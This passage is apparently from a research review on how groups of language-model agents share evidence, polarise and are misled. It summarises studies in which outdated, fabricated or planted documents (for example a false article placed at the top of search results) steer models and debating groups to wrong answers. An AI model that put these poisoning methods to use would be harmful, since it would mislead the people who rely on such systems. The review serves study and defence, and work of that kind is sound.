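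In one of the paper's examples, two agents start with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 that B is better. The first tries B ten times, succeeds seven times and moves to 0.88. The second would move to 0.68 if it fully trusted the first agent's report, but with m = 2 it reaches only 0.45. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second agent will trust the first agent's next report even less.

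Under the same formula, the outcome depends heavily on the second agent's starting belief. Having started at 0.30, it would reach just over 0.50 after another run of seven successes and would then begin to test B for itself. If it had started at 0.20, the first report would have raised its belief only to 0.27. The gap between the two agents' beliefs would then be 0.61, and the second agent would ignore every further report unless the first agent's belief fell.

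O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with groups of two to 20 agents and values of m from 0 to 3. Without mistrust (m = 0), every group reached a consensus, usually the correct one. In the version where agents ignore distant peers, 50% of runs across all settings ended in polarisation, 40% in true consensus and 10% in false consensus. These proportions depend on the chosen settings, so O'Connor and Weatherall caution against reading much into them. The harmful effect of stronger mistrust, described earlier, is more informative because it generally held across those settings.

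They count a run as polarised even if only one agent disagrees with the rest. The agents who accept the truth are more than 99% sure of it, but the others may hold any belief at or below 0.5 that is too far from their peers' for them to be influenced, so some are merely doubtful. In a second version of the model, d × m can exceed 1, and agents take a distant peer's report as evidence against what it seems to show. Whenever agents in this version split, they form two confident camps, one above 0.99 and the other below 0.01.

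O'Connor and Weatherall also tried several other formulas for trust, and found stable polarisation only when distant agents had no influence on each other at all. At m = 1, where agents always keep some influence over one another, every group eventually agreed, but took two to three times as long on average as groups without mistrust. A language model that reads a peer's rationale is probably influenced a little by it, which makes permanent division less likely. But if deliberation stops after two rounds, a group that would have agreed after twenty will still be divided when the system takes its answer.

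Distrust can only do harm in these simulations because all the evidence is sound, but it may help when some evidence is bad. *Scientific Polarization* describes a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one biased agent keeps reporting inflated results for the worse option. The other agents do better when they can give less weight to a source whose results look improbable to them. With this rule, agents judge the evidence instead of the peer's conclusion, but the rule can still fail because agents whom the biased source has already persuaded find its later results plausible and continue to trust it.

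Distrust can also carry over from one subject to another. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor give each agent beliefs on several unrelated questions and let it judge peers by their answers to all of them. The groups tend to divide into factions with opposed beliefs, and an agent's belief on one question becomes strongly correlated with its beliefs on the others. Forecasting agents that remembered one another's past answers might likewise discount a sound report on one question because they had disagreed with its source on another.

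### Arguments that never reach the other side

Agents who trust each other completely can remain divided if they do not pass on all their evidence. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* isolates this cause by simulating agents who share one correct understanding of how each piece of evidence bears on the claim, accept whatever they receive, and never count the same piece twice. Two agents with the same evidence therefore always have the same belief, so any disagreement must come from evidence that only one of them has.

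In each round, an agent may pass one piece of evidence to its neighbours. Depending on which of the framework's three rules applies, the agent shares a random piece, the piece it received most recently (with a 10% chance of picking another), or the piece that most strongly supports its current position.

The last rule can make a disagreement permanent. Suppose the archive agent has three independent articles that favour staying, with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 2. Its odds for staying are 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96. The news agent has three equally strong reports against staying, so its probability is 0.04. Each sends its strongest piece, which shifts the other's odds by a factor of 4, to 6 to 1 and 1 to 6, or 0.86 and 0.14. Each agent's strongest piece is still the one it has already sent, so further rounds change nothing, although the full evidence is evenly balanced and supports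 0.5. Random sharing would eventually pass on all six pieces and bring both agents to 0.5.

A short rationale probably resembles the rule of sharing the strongest piece, because an agent with room for only one or two reasons will tend to choose those that best support its answer. This is a particular problem for stale evidence, because an article's date favours neither staying nor leaving. An agent that shares only what supports its position therefore has no reason to mention the date, even though the other agent needs it to discount the article correctly.

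The framework also lets a modeller silence agents whose beliefs have moved little from where they started. Only agents with one-sided evidence then speak. An agent that has read both sides and remains near its starting point does not share what it knows with the others.

### Whether language models stay divided

Most relevant experiments with language models assign the models opposing sides instead of letting disagreement arise from documents. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, arranged 60 three-round debates between different models on six policy motions, and assigned one model to each side. After each of its speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%.

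Both sides started out too confident and became more so, even after reading each other's arguments. Mean confidence was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. By the end, each model put its own chance of winning above 75% in 61.7% of the debates.

Prasad and Nguyen also ran three sets of 60 debates between copies of the same model. In one set, they told the models that each had exactly a 50% chance of winning. Confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%, but no debate ended with both sides above 75%. Without this information, confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, and both sides ended above 75% in 35.0% of debates. This happened in 32.5% of all 240 debates, so the 61.7% describes the setting with the most mutual overconfidence.

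This is the clearest evidence that language models can grow more confident on opposite sides, but it is weak evidence about agents with conflicting documents. These models were told to argue for their side, and a model can expect to win a debate while doubting that its side is right. They also stated their confidence before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so each knew its own latest arguments but not the other's. This may explain part of the rise in confidence, although a rational debater would allow for it. The ten models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

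*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* found no polarisation in its baseline runs. Four simulated participants started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, discussed a question until they agreed, and then rated it again individually. Across 24 configurations of three models and various prompt wordings, the mean rating moved by −0.09 points, with a standard deviation of 0.56. In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's final mean was between 1 and 2, which looks like compromise.

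The researchers then tried four instructions that they expected to push opinions towards the extreme, but none clearly increased polarisation. Telling participants to say what they really thought made the discussions two and a half times as long but left the ratings near the middle.

However, the experiment could hardly have found two lasting camps, because it measured movement of the group's mean towards an extreme, none of the participants started on the negative side, and they had to continue until they agreed. They also had assigned ratings instead of private documents, which may explain why even the mean did not move. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework* explains the human tendency to move towards extremes as a reasonable response to new arguments. People who lean the same way for different reasons become more confident when they hear each other's reasons. For example, if three agents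 are each at 0.8 because of a different document with a ratio of 4, combining the documents should move them all to 0.985. The experiment's participants had no private evidence, so they had much less to learn from one another.

InfoDelphi is closer to the case in question because its agents had read different documents and had no sides to defend. They mostly converged, though less than agents with identical documents. But nobody had tampered with the documents, so we can't infer from this how often bad evidence would leave a group divided.

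A test with deliberately bad documents could also distinguish the two causes of lasting division. If the agents still disagreed after reading all of each other's documents, they would have to be judging the sources differently. If they agreed after reading the documents but not after reading only the rationales, the cause would be incomplete sharing. No published experiment appears to have compared these conditions with language models.

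Human groups usually move closer to agreement when they talk. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a contested policy by text for ten minutes. Beforehand, some participants watched an unrelated video, some wrote down their own reasoning, and some talked their views through with a neutral chatbot. On a seven-point scale, the gap between a group's most extreme members narrowed by an average of 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after writing and 0.56 after the chatbot.

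Members held opposing views at the start in 303 of the groups, and the other 88 were one-sided. Compared with the video, the chatbot improved discussion quality by 0.38 standard deviations in the two-sided groups but made almost no difference in the one-sided groups. One-sided groups also had worse discussions overall, with a larger share of off-topic messages. Disagreement may therefore make people justify their views more carefully, which is some reason not to remove it from a group of agents before they have talked. But the comparison covers only how well people argued, so it does not show whether two-sided groups came closer to agreement or to the truth.

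The human result is evidence of convergence more than division, but it has limits. Everyone in a group had read the same neutral briefing, so their disagreements came from opinions and values. The policy questions also had no correct answer, so no one could tell whether a consensus was false. Every group held a discussion, so some of the narrowing might have come just from people answering the question a second time.

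Before the group discussion, participants who had written down their reasoning alone took slightly more extreme positions than those who had watched the video (a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, p = 0.041). This difference disappeared after the discussion. A language-model agent also reasons alone over its private documents before it hears from other agents, but its peers may be working from documents it has never seen, which was not the case for these participants.

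## What agents tell each other, and what is lost

An agent can judge from a peer's rationale whether the argument makes sense. But a rationale of one or two sentences has little room for details that would show that the document behind it is old, unreliable or forged.

### A stale article in one sentence

Suppose the archive agent has an article from a regional business newspaper, dated October of last year. The article repeats a company press release announcing that the board had extended the chief executive's contract by two years. In its rationale the agent writes, "The board has extended her contract, so she will very probably stay." The first half of that sentence is true, but the agent has left out the date, the newspaper and the press release.

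When the news agent reads the sentence, its own forecast that she stays is 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. If it assumes the extension is current news, it might assign a likelihood ratio of 4 and move to 0.50. If it knew that the extension was older than the hiring of the search firm, it might use a ratio of 1.2 and move only to 0.23.

Further harm can follow when messages don't show that two statements share a source. Suppose one of the filings agent's documents repeats the same press release, and the agent's rationale also mentions the new contract. The news agent knows that its two peers have different private documents, so it has some reason to treat their statements as independent. It multiplies its odds by 4 twice, and a single press release from last year moves its probability from 0.20 to 0.80.

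InfoDelphi, by Li and colleagues, collects the identifiers of the documents each agent used but does not show them to the agent's peers in the round-two prompt. Including them would show when two agents had relied on the same public document, but not when they had relied on two rewrites of one press release, which have different identifiers.

### What a message has to carry

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, by Yi-Yun Chu and Xiaobin Shen, separates three ways in which such a message can fail. Sufficiency is whether the message format can hold the information that the joint forecast needs. Selection is whether the sender finds the relevant evidence and sends it, and utilisation is whether the recipient uses it correctly. The archive agent's rationale failed at selection, because it left out the date when one more clause could have included it.

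Sufficiency has an exact measure when agents report only probabilities. Let Y be the yes-or-no outcome, S the public evidence, U all the private evidence taken together, and P the list of the agents' probabilities. The reporting loss is

H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

Each H is the average logarithmic loss of the best possible forecast given the information after the bar. The logarithmic loss is −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The reporting loss is therefore how much this average rises when a perfect forecaster hears the agents' probabilities instead of their evidence. Chu and Shen assume that every agent reports exactly the probability its evidence supports, so any loss comes from the format, not the agents' mistakes.

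In their simplest example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the supplier delivered. Both types are equally likely, so each agent honestly reports a 50% chance of a match, as with the two coins described earlier, and the answer remains unknown. The reporting loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, the largest possible on a yes-or-no question.

In a fuller version, the product also had to meet requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities by the best available formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a language model gave it in all 60. If a higher rating also satisfies a lower requirement, only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as the formula.

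To test the effect of selecting which evidence to send, Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual of 16 or 64 entries, with room for 64 tokens of messages. When the first agent sent its code and the second replied with the matching entry, both sizes of the Qwen model they tested answered all 100 cases correctly. When the second agent instead sent as many entries as would fit, without knowing the code, the score was 74 out of 100. A more compact encoding of the manual removed this difference in the 50 cases where they tried it, so asking first helps mainly when the full evidence will not fit.

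Whole articles seldom fit in a rationale, so it could help the news agent to ask for the one detail it needs, the date of the contract extension. It cannot ask in InfoDelphi, because the agents' second messages are their final forecasts. Models also don't always ask when they can. Gemma, a smaller model, failed to send the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

An agent can receive all the information and still fail to use it. Given a full manual of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and it needed a higher reasoning limit to answer all 25.

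### Whether numbers alone can add information

Probabilities are not always a poor substitute for evidence. In another of the tasks, three agents each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty, and all of them see one public inspection. Given the true state of the machine, the readings are independent. The agents' probabilities then determine the exact joint answer:

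joint log-odds = sum of the agents' log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds from the public evidence alone,

where n is the number of agents. The subtraction is needed because every agent has already counted the public evidence. Suppose an inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates a fault, and so do all three sensors. The inspection gives odds of 3 to 1, and each sensor multiplies them by 7/3, so each agent reports odds of 7 to 1, or 0.875. The formula gives 7³/3², or about 38 to 1, which is a probability of 0.974. In the experiment, it recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings with both Qwen models.

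This result contradicts a claim that Li and colleagues make in favour of rationales. They argue that if agents exchange only numbers, each agent's forecasts form a Markov chain, a sequence in which every step depends only on the one before. An agent's evidence determines its first forecast, which determines its second, and so on. By the data processing inequality, anything computed from a number alone cannot contain more information about the outcome than the number did. They conclude that over the rounds "information with the ground truth can only decrease".

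An agent's second forecast depends on its first and on the other agents' probabilities, which depend on evidence that the agent has never seen. In the sensor task with an uninformative inspection, a single reading provides about 0.08 nats of information about the machine (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). After an agent hears from the other two agents, who share only their probabilities, it has about 0.21 nats, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 78%.

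Li and colleagues cite Shin's *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) for the inequality, but its theorem is narrower. It concerns the agents' combined outputs, which can contain no more information than before even when one agent has learned a great deal from the others, as happens with the sensors. The theorem also requires that the agents receive their evidence once, at the start, and afterwards work only from the previous round's outputs. Shin explicitly excludes debates whose prompts show the evidence again each round. InfoDelphi's round-two prompt repeats the evidence, with or without rationales, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

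Where the theorem applies, it covers words as well as numbers. Li and colleagues write that rationales turn a closed system into an open one, but Shin considers a debate closed unless someone goes back to the evidence, however much the agents write. For example, if no first-round message gives the date of the archive agent's article, and nobody looks at the article again, no later message can supply the date.

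Shin also offers some evidence that arguments drift away from their sources during debate. On 300 scientific claims, accuracy under one debate format was 88% of the accuracy without debate, while a score for how well the supplied evidence supported the agents' statements fell by 43%. That drop may overstate the drift, because the automatic score compares each statement with one passage at a time and gives no credit for a sound inference from two passages.

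Rationales are still useful, since InfoDelphi's forecasts got worse when Li and colleagues removed them. This is probably because an agent can't use a peer's number properly without determining what the public evidence supports by itself and whether the peer's private evidence is independent of its own. Language models forecasting from news articles can't determine either precisely.

A forecast shared only as a number also gives other agents no way to tell that the evidence behind it is bad. If the public evidence about the chief executive supports even odds, the sensor formula combines the first-round forecasts of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.95 into a probability of 0.67 that she stays. The simple average is 0.48, and the formula would give 0.10 without the archive agent. The formula gives the archive agent's forecast full weight because it assumes that every report rests on sound evidence.

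### Hidden profiles

In the connector problem, agents must combine two facts that they would readily mention if asked. Often agents don't know which of their facts matter. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this difficulty in people with a task known as a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone has favour the wrong answer. The 65 puzzles in HiddenBench follow the same design.

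In one of its puzzles, four agents choose between three destinations. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave North Hill, which has a driveway as well as the blocked trails. No agent would reach that answer alone, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

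The researchers wrote three of the puzzles, adapted five from experiments with people and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated puzzle only if, before discussion, agents with all the facts answered correctly at least 80% of the time and agents with the facts divided among them did so no more than 20% of the time.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, when the facts were divided among agents, the 15 models' accuracy ranged from 8% to 22% before discussion and averaged 30.1% afterwards. Gemini-2.5-Pro improved most, by 45 percentage points to 67%, but it reached 98% when one agent had every fact. GPT-5-Nano did not improve. People had the same trouble in a test on three puzzles. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4%.

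The failure could lie in sharing the facts or in reasoning from them. To find out, the researchers changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the puzzles:

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gave one or two facts and a reason against the leading option, then all voted | 80.0% | 72.7% |
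| Every agent disclosed all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the facts were shared, both models nearly always used them correctly, so the main failure is in sharing them. The weaker groups settled on an option early, with messages such as "I agree", before anyone had mentioned the private facts. The better groups noticed when a peer's fact was new to them and asked for more. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy on three puzzles to 47%, from 23% in the best run without special instructions, but forcing them to share everything helped more.

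These models date from 2025, and newer ones may share private facts more readily. The larger limitation for this report is that every private fact in the puzzles is true and contributes to the right answer, so a rule that forces agents to disclose everything can hardly fail.

### When private facts mislead

*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) removed this built-in advantage. Its benchmark, CrossProfile, has 60 decision problems with 12 facts each. Five facts support the right option, three are decoys that favour a competitor, and four are irrelevant. Decoys are true but misleading by themselves. In one problem, a hospital is choosing a scanner supplier, and a decoy states that the weaker candidate passed every electrical safety inspection. Each group of facts can be public or private, so every problem has eight versions with identical text.

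The agents state all their facts in a scripted discussion. A selection rule then compresses the discussion into a short memory, and a language model decides from that memory alone. One natural rule keeps the facts that the fewest agents mentioned, since groups tend to neglect these. This rule led to the right decision in 90% to 97% of cases when the supporting facts were private and the decoys public, as in a hidden profile, but in only 18% to 40% when this was reversed. Averaged over all eight versions, it was no better than keeping facts at random (64.0% against 64.5% for one model, 63.0% against 63.4% for another).

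Keeping the facts relevant to the decision worked better on average but failed in the hidden-profile version, because decoys are relevant too. Even with perfect relevance labels, accuracy there was 23 to 31 percentage points lower than with the rarest-first rule. Accuracy depended on how far the supporting facts outnumbered the decoys in the memory, whichever rule had produced it. Outdated or planted private evidence would presumably act like a private decoy, so a system that favours facts known to only one agent would make it especially prominent.

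Imel and colleagues also found a bias in the model that makes the decision. It treated the number of agents behind a fact as evidence for that fact. Each line of the memory begins with a tag showing which agents stated the fact. With all 12 facts in the memory, the right option always had the same lead, so the tags should have made no difference. Yet in the hidden-profile version, removing them raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 97.2%. Attaching the tags to facts at random also helped, by about 13 points in two smaller models, so the order of the lines cannot explain the effect.

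Sometimes that is sensible, since several witnesses are more credible than one. In CrossProfile, however, the experimenters gave the public facts to every agent, so the number of tags contained no extra information. The same is true of the public documents in InfoDelphi, and of a false story that reaches three agents in three rewritten versions. Removing the tags is not a safe remedy, because it lowered one model's accuracy by 11 points when the supporting facts were public and the decoys private.

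When the agents held unscripted discussions of the HiddenBench puzzles, most of the evidence never reached the memory. A decision model that read the complete transcript was right in 22% to 34% of cases, worse than deciding without notes (34% to 37%). A text search of the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash transcripts found only 1.7% of private facts stated in full, though such a search misses paraphrases. Asking agents to give their evidence before their recommendation raised the accuracy of decisions made from the full transcript by 31 points for Llama-3.1-8B and made no detectable difference for Qwen2.5-7B. Other designs use a separate controller to draw out private facts.

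### When only dissenters disclose evidence

People in a meeting often speak up because they think the group is about to make a mistake. In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) use a mathematical model to study whether this habit brings out enough evidence. In the model, r pieces of evidence support the better of two options and w pieces support the worse one, where r > w. Each agent starts with k pieces drawn at random and votes for the option that more of them support. Agents who disagree with the majority then disclose every piece they have that supports their own view, everyone adds these to their own evidence, and all vote again. Deliberation ends when no dissenter has anything new to disclose.

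Write m for the total r + w, and let k be odd, to rule out ties at the start. As the number of agents grows, the theorem gives these results:

- If k ≤ w, the probability that the group ends up choosing the worse option approaches 1.
- If w < k < m(w − 1)/r, or if k > m(w + 1)/r, the probability that it ends up choosing the better option approaches 1.

A large group can agree on the worse option even though its initial majority is almost certainly right. Suppose five true pieces of evidence support the better option, four support the worse, and each agent holds three. The dissenters together hold all four pieces for the worse option, and they disclose them. No agent has more than three pieces for the better option, so everyone now votes for the worse one. Nobody disagrees any longer, so nobody has a reason to disclose the five pieces that would have corrected the error.

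When 60 pieces of evidence favour the better option and 40 favour the worse one, agents avoid a false consensus only if each starts with more than 40 of the 100 pieces. If each holds between 41 and 63, the first disclosure still turns the majority the wrong way, but some agents keep their original view. As dissenters, they then disclose all the evidence for their side, which brings the whole group to the right answer. If each holds between 69 and 79, the majority stays right throughout, but a minority remains convinced of the worse option because the majority never has to disclose its evidence. The same rule can therefore produce either false consensus or lasting division, depending on how much each agent has read.

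The theorem does not guarantee the right answer when some of the evidence can be false. Bauer and Haret define the better option as the one with more pieces of evidence, and their agents count every piece equally and cannot reject any. If someone plants ten false pieces for the worse option, the balance goes from 60 to 40 to 60 to 50, and each agent needs more than 50 pieces, instead of more than 40, for the guarantee to hold. If someone plants 21, the false side leads by 61 to 60, and the conditions that used to guarantee the right answer now guarantee the wrong one. Agents with few pieces each might still end up right, but only because, under the theorem, such groups settle on the side with less evidence.

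Dissenters in the model are also sincere, whereas an agent told to dissent gains nothing useful to disclose. When the HiddenBench researchers instructed one agent in four to dissent, GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23% to 49%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash groups fell from 89% to 31%.

### Sharing bad evidence

Sharing everything helps a group with bad evidence only if someone can recognise the bad items after seeing them. HiddenBench, CrossProfile and the tasks of Chu and Shen do not test this, because they contain no false documents. The only wrong information comes from the sensors, whose error rate the agents know. Forwarding the archive agent's whole article would reveal its date, but a convincing forgery would just reach more readers with no more reason to doubt it than the first one had.

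## How false evidence moves one agent and then the group

A bad document harms a group only if the agent that reads it believes it. That agent could protect the others by noticing that the document is outdated, from a poor source, or made up, but experiments with single models suggest that agents often miss all three problems.

### Whether an agent notices an old document

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed, covering medicine, law, software and online platform policies. In 2024, for instance, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies, so a legal summary that was accurate in 2023 now supports a wrong answer. Ahmed and colleagues counted a model as misled only if it answered correctly without a document and then wrongly after reading a genuine but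 outdated one.

An outdated document with a neutral header giving its year overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. These percentages come from only about 50 questions per model. The open models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they used documents readily but were poor at telling which ones still applied. In a test of GPT-5.5, a newer model, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, though the prompt apparently included the instruction to follow the document.

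To find out why the year helped so little, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the changes and showed models the same old document twice, once with a current date before the change and once with a date after it. The models mostly gave the same answer both times. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

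A publication date is therefore much less useful to a model than a statement of what has changed since. When evidence is divided among agents, one agent may hold an outdated document while another holds the newer fact that shows it is outdated. The archive agent, for example, may be able to see that its article about the contract is a year old, but the fact that makes the article obsolete is in the news agent's report about the search firm.

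The agent's own memory is also a weak safeguard, because models know recent changes less well than old ones. All 12 models in the study were nearly perfect on medical advice that had changed long before their training. On recent changes, accuracy was 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.61 for the smaller Qwen model, although the recent questions may also have been harder. Forecasting questions usually depend on even more recent events.

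A date can even make matters worse if it records the wrong thing. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked about a particular day. For example, an older version listed a hockey player's team as the Columbus Blue Jackets, a newer one listed the Boston Bruins, and the question concerned July 2025. Each version carried the date of its last revision, which was enough to find the answer, and a collection date, which recorded only when someone had downloaded it.

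For 595 pages, Oh and colleagues labelled one version with a collection date matching the day in the question and the other with the day after. Giving the matching date to the older version instead of the newer one lowered the accuracy of five open-weight models by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Phi-4's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. In a smaller test, large losses remained even when the prompt told the models not to choose by collection date. The losses were much smaller when both collection dates were far from the day in the question.

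GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on Wikipedia pages, so the strongest current models may have largely overcome this weakness. Reasoning before answering also cut Qwen3.5's loss from 30.1 points to 11.1. But a system that runs a cheaper model and stamps each document with its download date could make the archive agent's old articles look current.

### Weak sources and planted documents

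*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, sets a reasonable standard for handling weak sources. A model should decline to answer if its only source is untrustworthy, and follow the better source if two conflict. A forecasting agent usually can't decline, but it can stay close to the probability it would have given without the untrustworthy source.

Just asking a model to judge its sources may not achieve this. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b judged how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

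Fabricated evidence can make even stronger models less likely to reject false claims. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 rejected 96.0% of a set of false claims without fabricated evidence and 58.8% in one of the conditions with it. Qwen2.5-72B's rejection rate fell from 98.4% to 56.8% between the same two conditions.

False evidence can mislead an agent even when it can search for other sources. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed a single false article at the top of the search results in an artificial web that also contained the truth. Accuracy fell sharply for every frontier model tested, although the models had unlimited access to true articles. They used their tools about as often as they did without the false article, and their stated confidence stayed high. Some failed after very little searching, while others searched extensively but didn't combine what they found.

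Models give the correct value much more often when the prompt includes a correct document. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), nine models with no document to check against repeated a planted false value 65% of the time and gave the correct value 14% of the time. With the right document in the prompt, they gave the correct value 66% of the time, or 50% when a retrieval system had to find the document first. But they pointed out the conflict in only about 26% of cases (up from 7%).

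Dividing the evidence among agents weakens this safeguard, because the false document and the correct one may go to different agents. The agent with the correct document can then correct the other only through a short rationale. If one agent holds both documents and follows the correct one without mentioning the false one, its peers get no warning that some of the evidence is false.

### A false passage and a single reader

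Becker and colleagues tested how false evidence affects a single agent and then a group. Their dataset, MINT, has 1,142 questions from three existing tests. In WinoGrande, a model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options. In ETHICS, it judges whether most people would consider an action ethical. Complex Web Questions contains factual questions that take several steps to answer. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a false fact that pointed to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda, for a total of 10,278 passages. Three open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, read the passages.

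A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model and task (an accuracy of 1 means every answer is right). To check that the falsehood itself was responsible, Becker and colleagues also tried filler text, a Wikipedia passage on another subject, and a false passage written for another question. These changed accuracy by at most 0.06, except that the false passage written for another question lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on ETHICS by 0.19. A relevant true passage raised accuracy.

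The style of the passage made little difference. No style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third compared with the plain false fact, so a claim phrased as a rumour misled the models nearly as much as a flat statement. This suggests that the models hardly discount a claim for sounding unreliable. However, the styles may not have been very distinct, since the people who checked a sample often disagreed about whether a passage matched its style.

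Many of the passages were too weak to mislead. For example, one question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). Its plain "false fact" says that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, and that this confuses travellers about dialling codes. Becker and colleagues therefore used only questions whose passage two judge models had verified for the debates. On ETHICS and Complex Web Questions, both judges had to agree that the passage contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one. On WinoGrande, whose sentences describe invented situations, the passage only had to support the wrong answer. This left 98 factual questions from Complex Web Questions, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande.

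The table shows how much accuracy a single agent lost to the plain false fact. In each cell, the first figure covers all questions and the second only the verified ones.

| Model | Complex Web Questions | ETHICS | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.17 / 0.29 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.16 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.12 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.69 | 0.24 / 0.42 |

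The debates therefore test unusually effective passages, especially on ETHICS. But the test was mild in another respect, because when all three models wrote false facts for the same questions, Llama-3.3-70B's did the least harm to every reader. GPT-OSS-120B lost 0.24 on WinoGrande after reading Llama's passages and 0.50 after reading its own.

### Comparing debate with a vote

In each debate, three agents running the same model discussed a question for up to five turns. Becker and colleagues gave the same false passage to none, one, two or all three agents. They did not instruct any agent to deceive, and in the main experiments they did not warn the agents that the passage might be false.

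The accuracy of such a debate is hard to interpret without comparing it with a majority vote taken before discussion. Suppose uninformed agents always answer correctly on their own and misinformed agents always answer wrongly. With one misinformed agent out of three, the vote would always be right. A debate that was also always right would look immune to misinformation, even though discussion had not improved on the vote. With two misinformed agents, the vote would always be wrong, so discussion would have improved accuracy even if the debate was right only a fifth of the time.

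Becker and colleagues therefore compare each debate with an exposure-matched baseline. They generate three independent answers from the same model, include the false passage in the prompt for as many of them as in the debate, and take a majority vote without discussion. In the chief executive example, the baseline would be a vote on the round-one answers. The news and filings agents would outvote the archive agent two to one, and the group would correctly predict that she leaves.

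In some debates, the agents decided by voting anonymously on their final answers. In others, they used what Becker and colleagues call consensus, where the last speaker's final answer became the group's, whether or not the others agreed. The table gives the debate's accuracy minus the baseline's, first for voting and then for consensus.

| Task and model | One misinformed | Two misinformed | Three misinformed |
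|---|---|---|---|
| Complex Web Questions, Llama-3.3-70B | −0.04 / −0.04 | −0.01 / +0.02 | +0.06 / +0.09 |
| Complex Web Questions, GLM-4.7-Flash | +0.01 / +0.04 | +0.19 / +0.29 | +0.18 / +0.27 |
| Complex Web Questions, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.00 / −0.03 | +0.13 / +0.13 | +0.11 / +0.12 |
| ETHICS, Llama-3.3-70B | −0.07 / −0.20 | +0.21 / +0.21 | +0.11 / +0.17 |
| ETHICS, GLM-4.7-Flash | −0.07 / −0.15 | +0.21 / +0.24 | +0.24 / +0.28 |
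| ETHICS, GPT-OSS-120B | −0.12 / −0.20 | +0.14 / +0.13 | +0.13 / +0.13 |
| WinoGrande, Llama-3.3-70B | −0.08 / −0.08 | −0.07 / −0.05 | −0.07 / −0.05 |
| WinoGrande, GLM-4.7-Flash | −0.02 / −0.05 | +0.14 / +0.15 | +0.05 / +0.12 |
| WinoGrande, GPT-OSS-120B | −0.06 / −0.12 | +0.12 / +0.12 | +0.10 / +0.09 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the baseline. On ETHICS it was worse for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.12 under voting and 0.15 to 0.20 under consensus. The losses under consensus remain significant after a correction for Becker and colleagues' 72 comparisons, but under voting only the loss for GPT-OSS-120B does. A group with one misinformed member can therefore seem robust simply because the other two outnumber it, and discussion sometimes removes that advantage.

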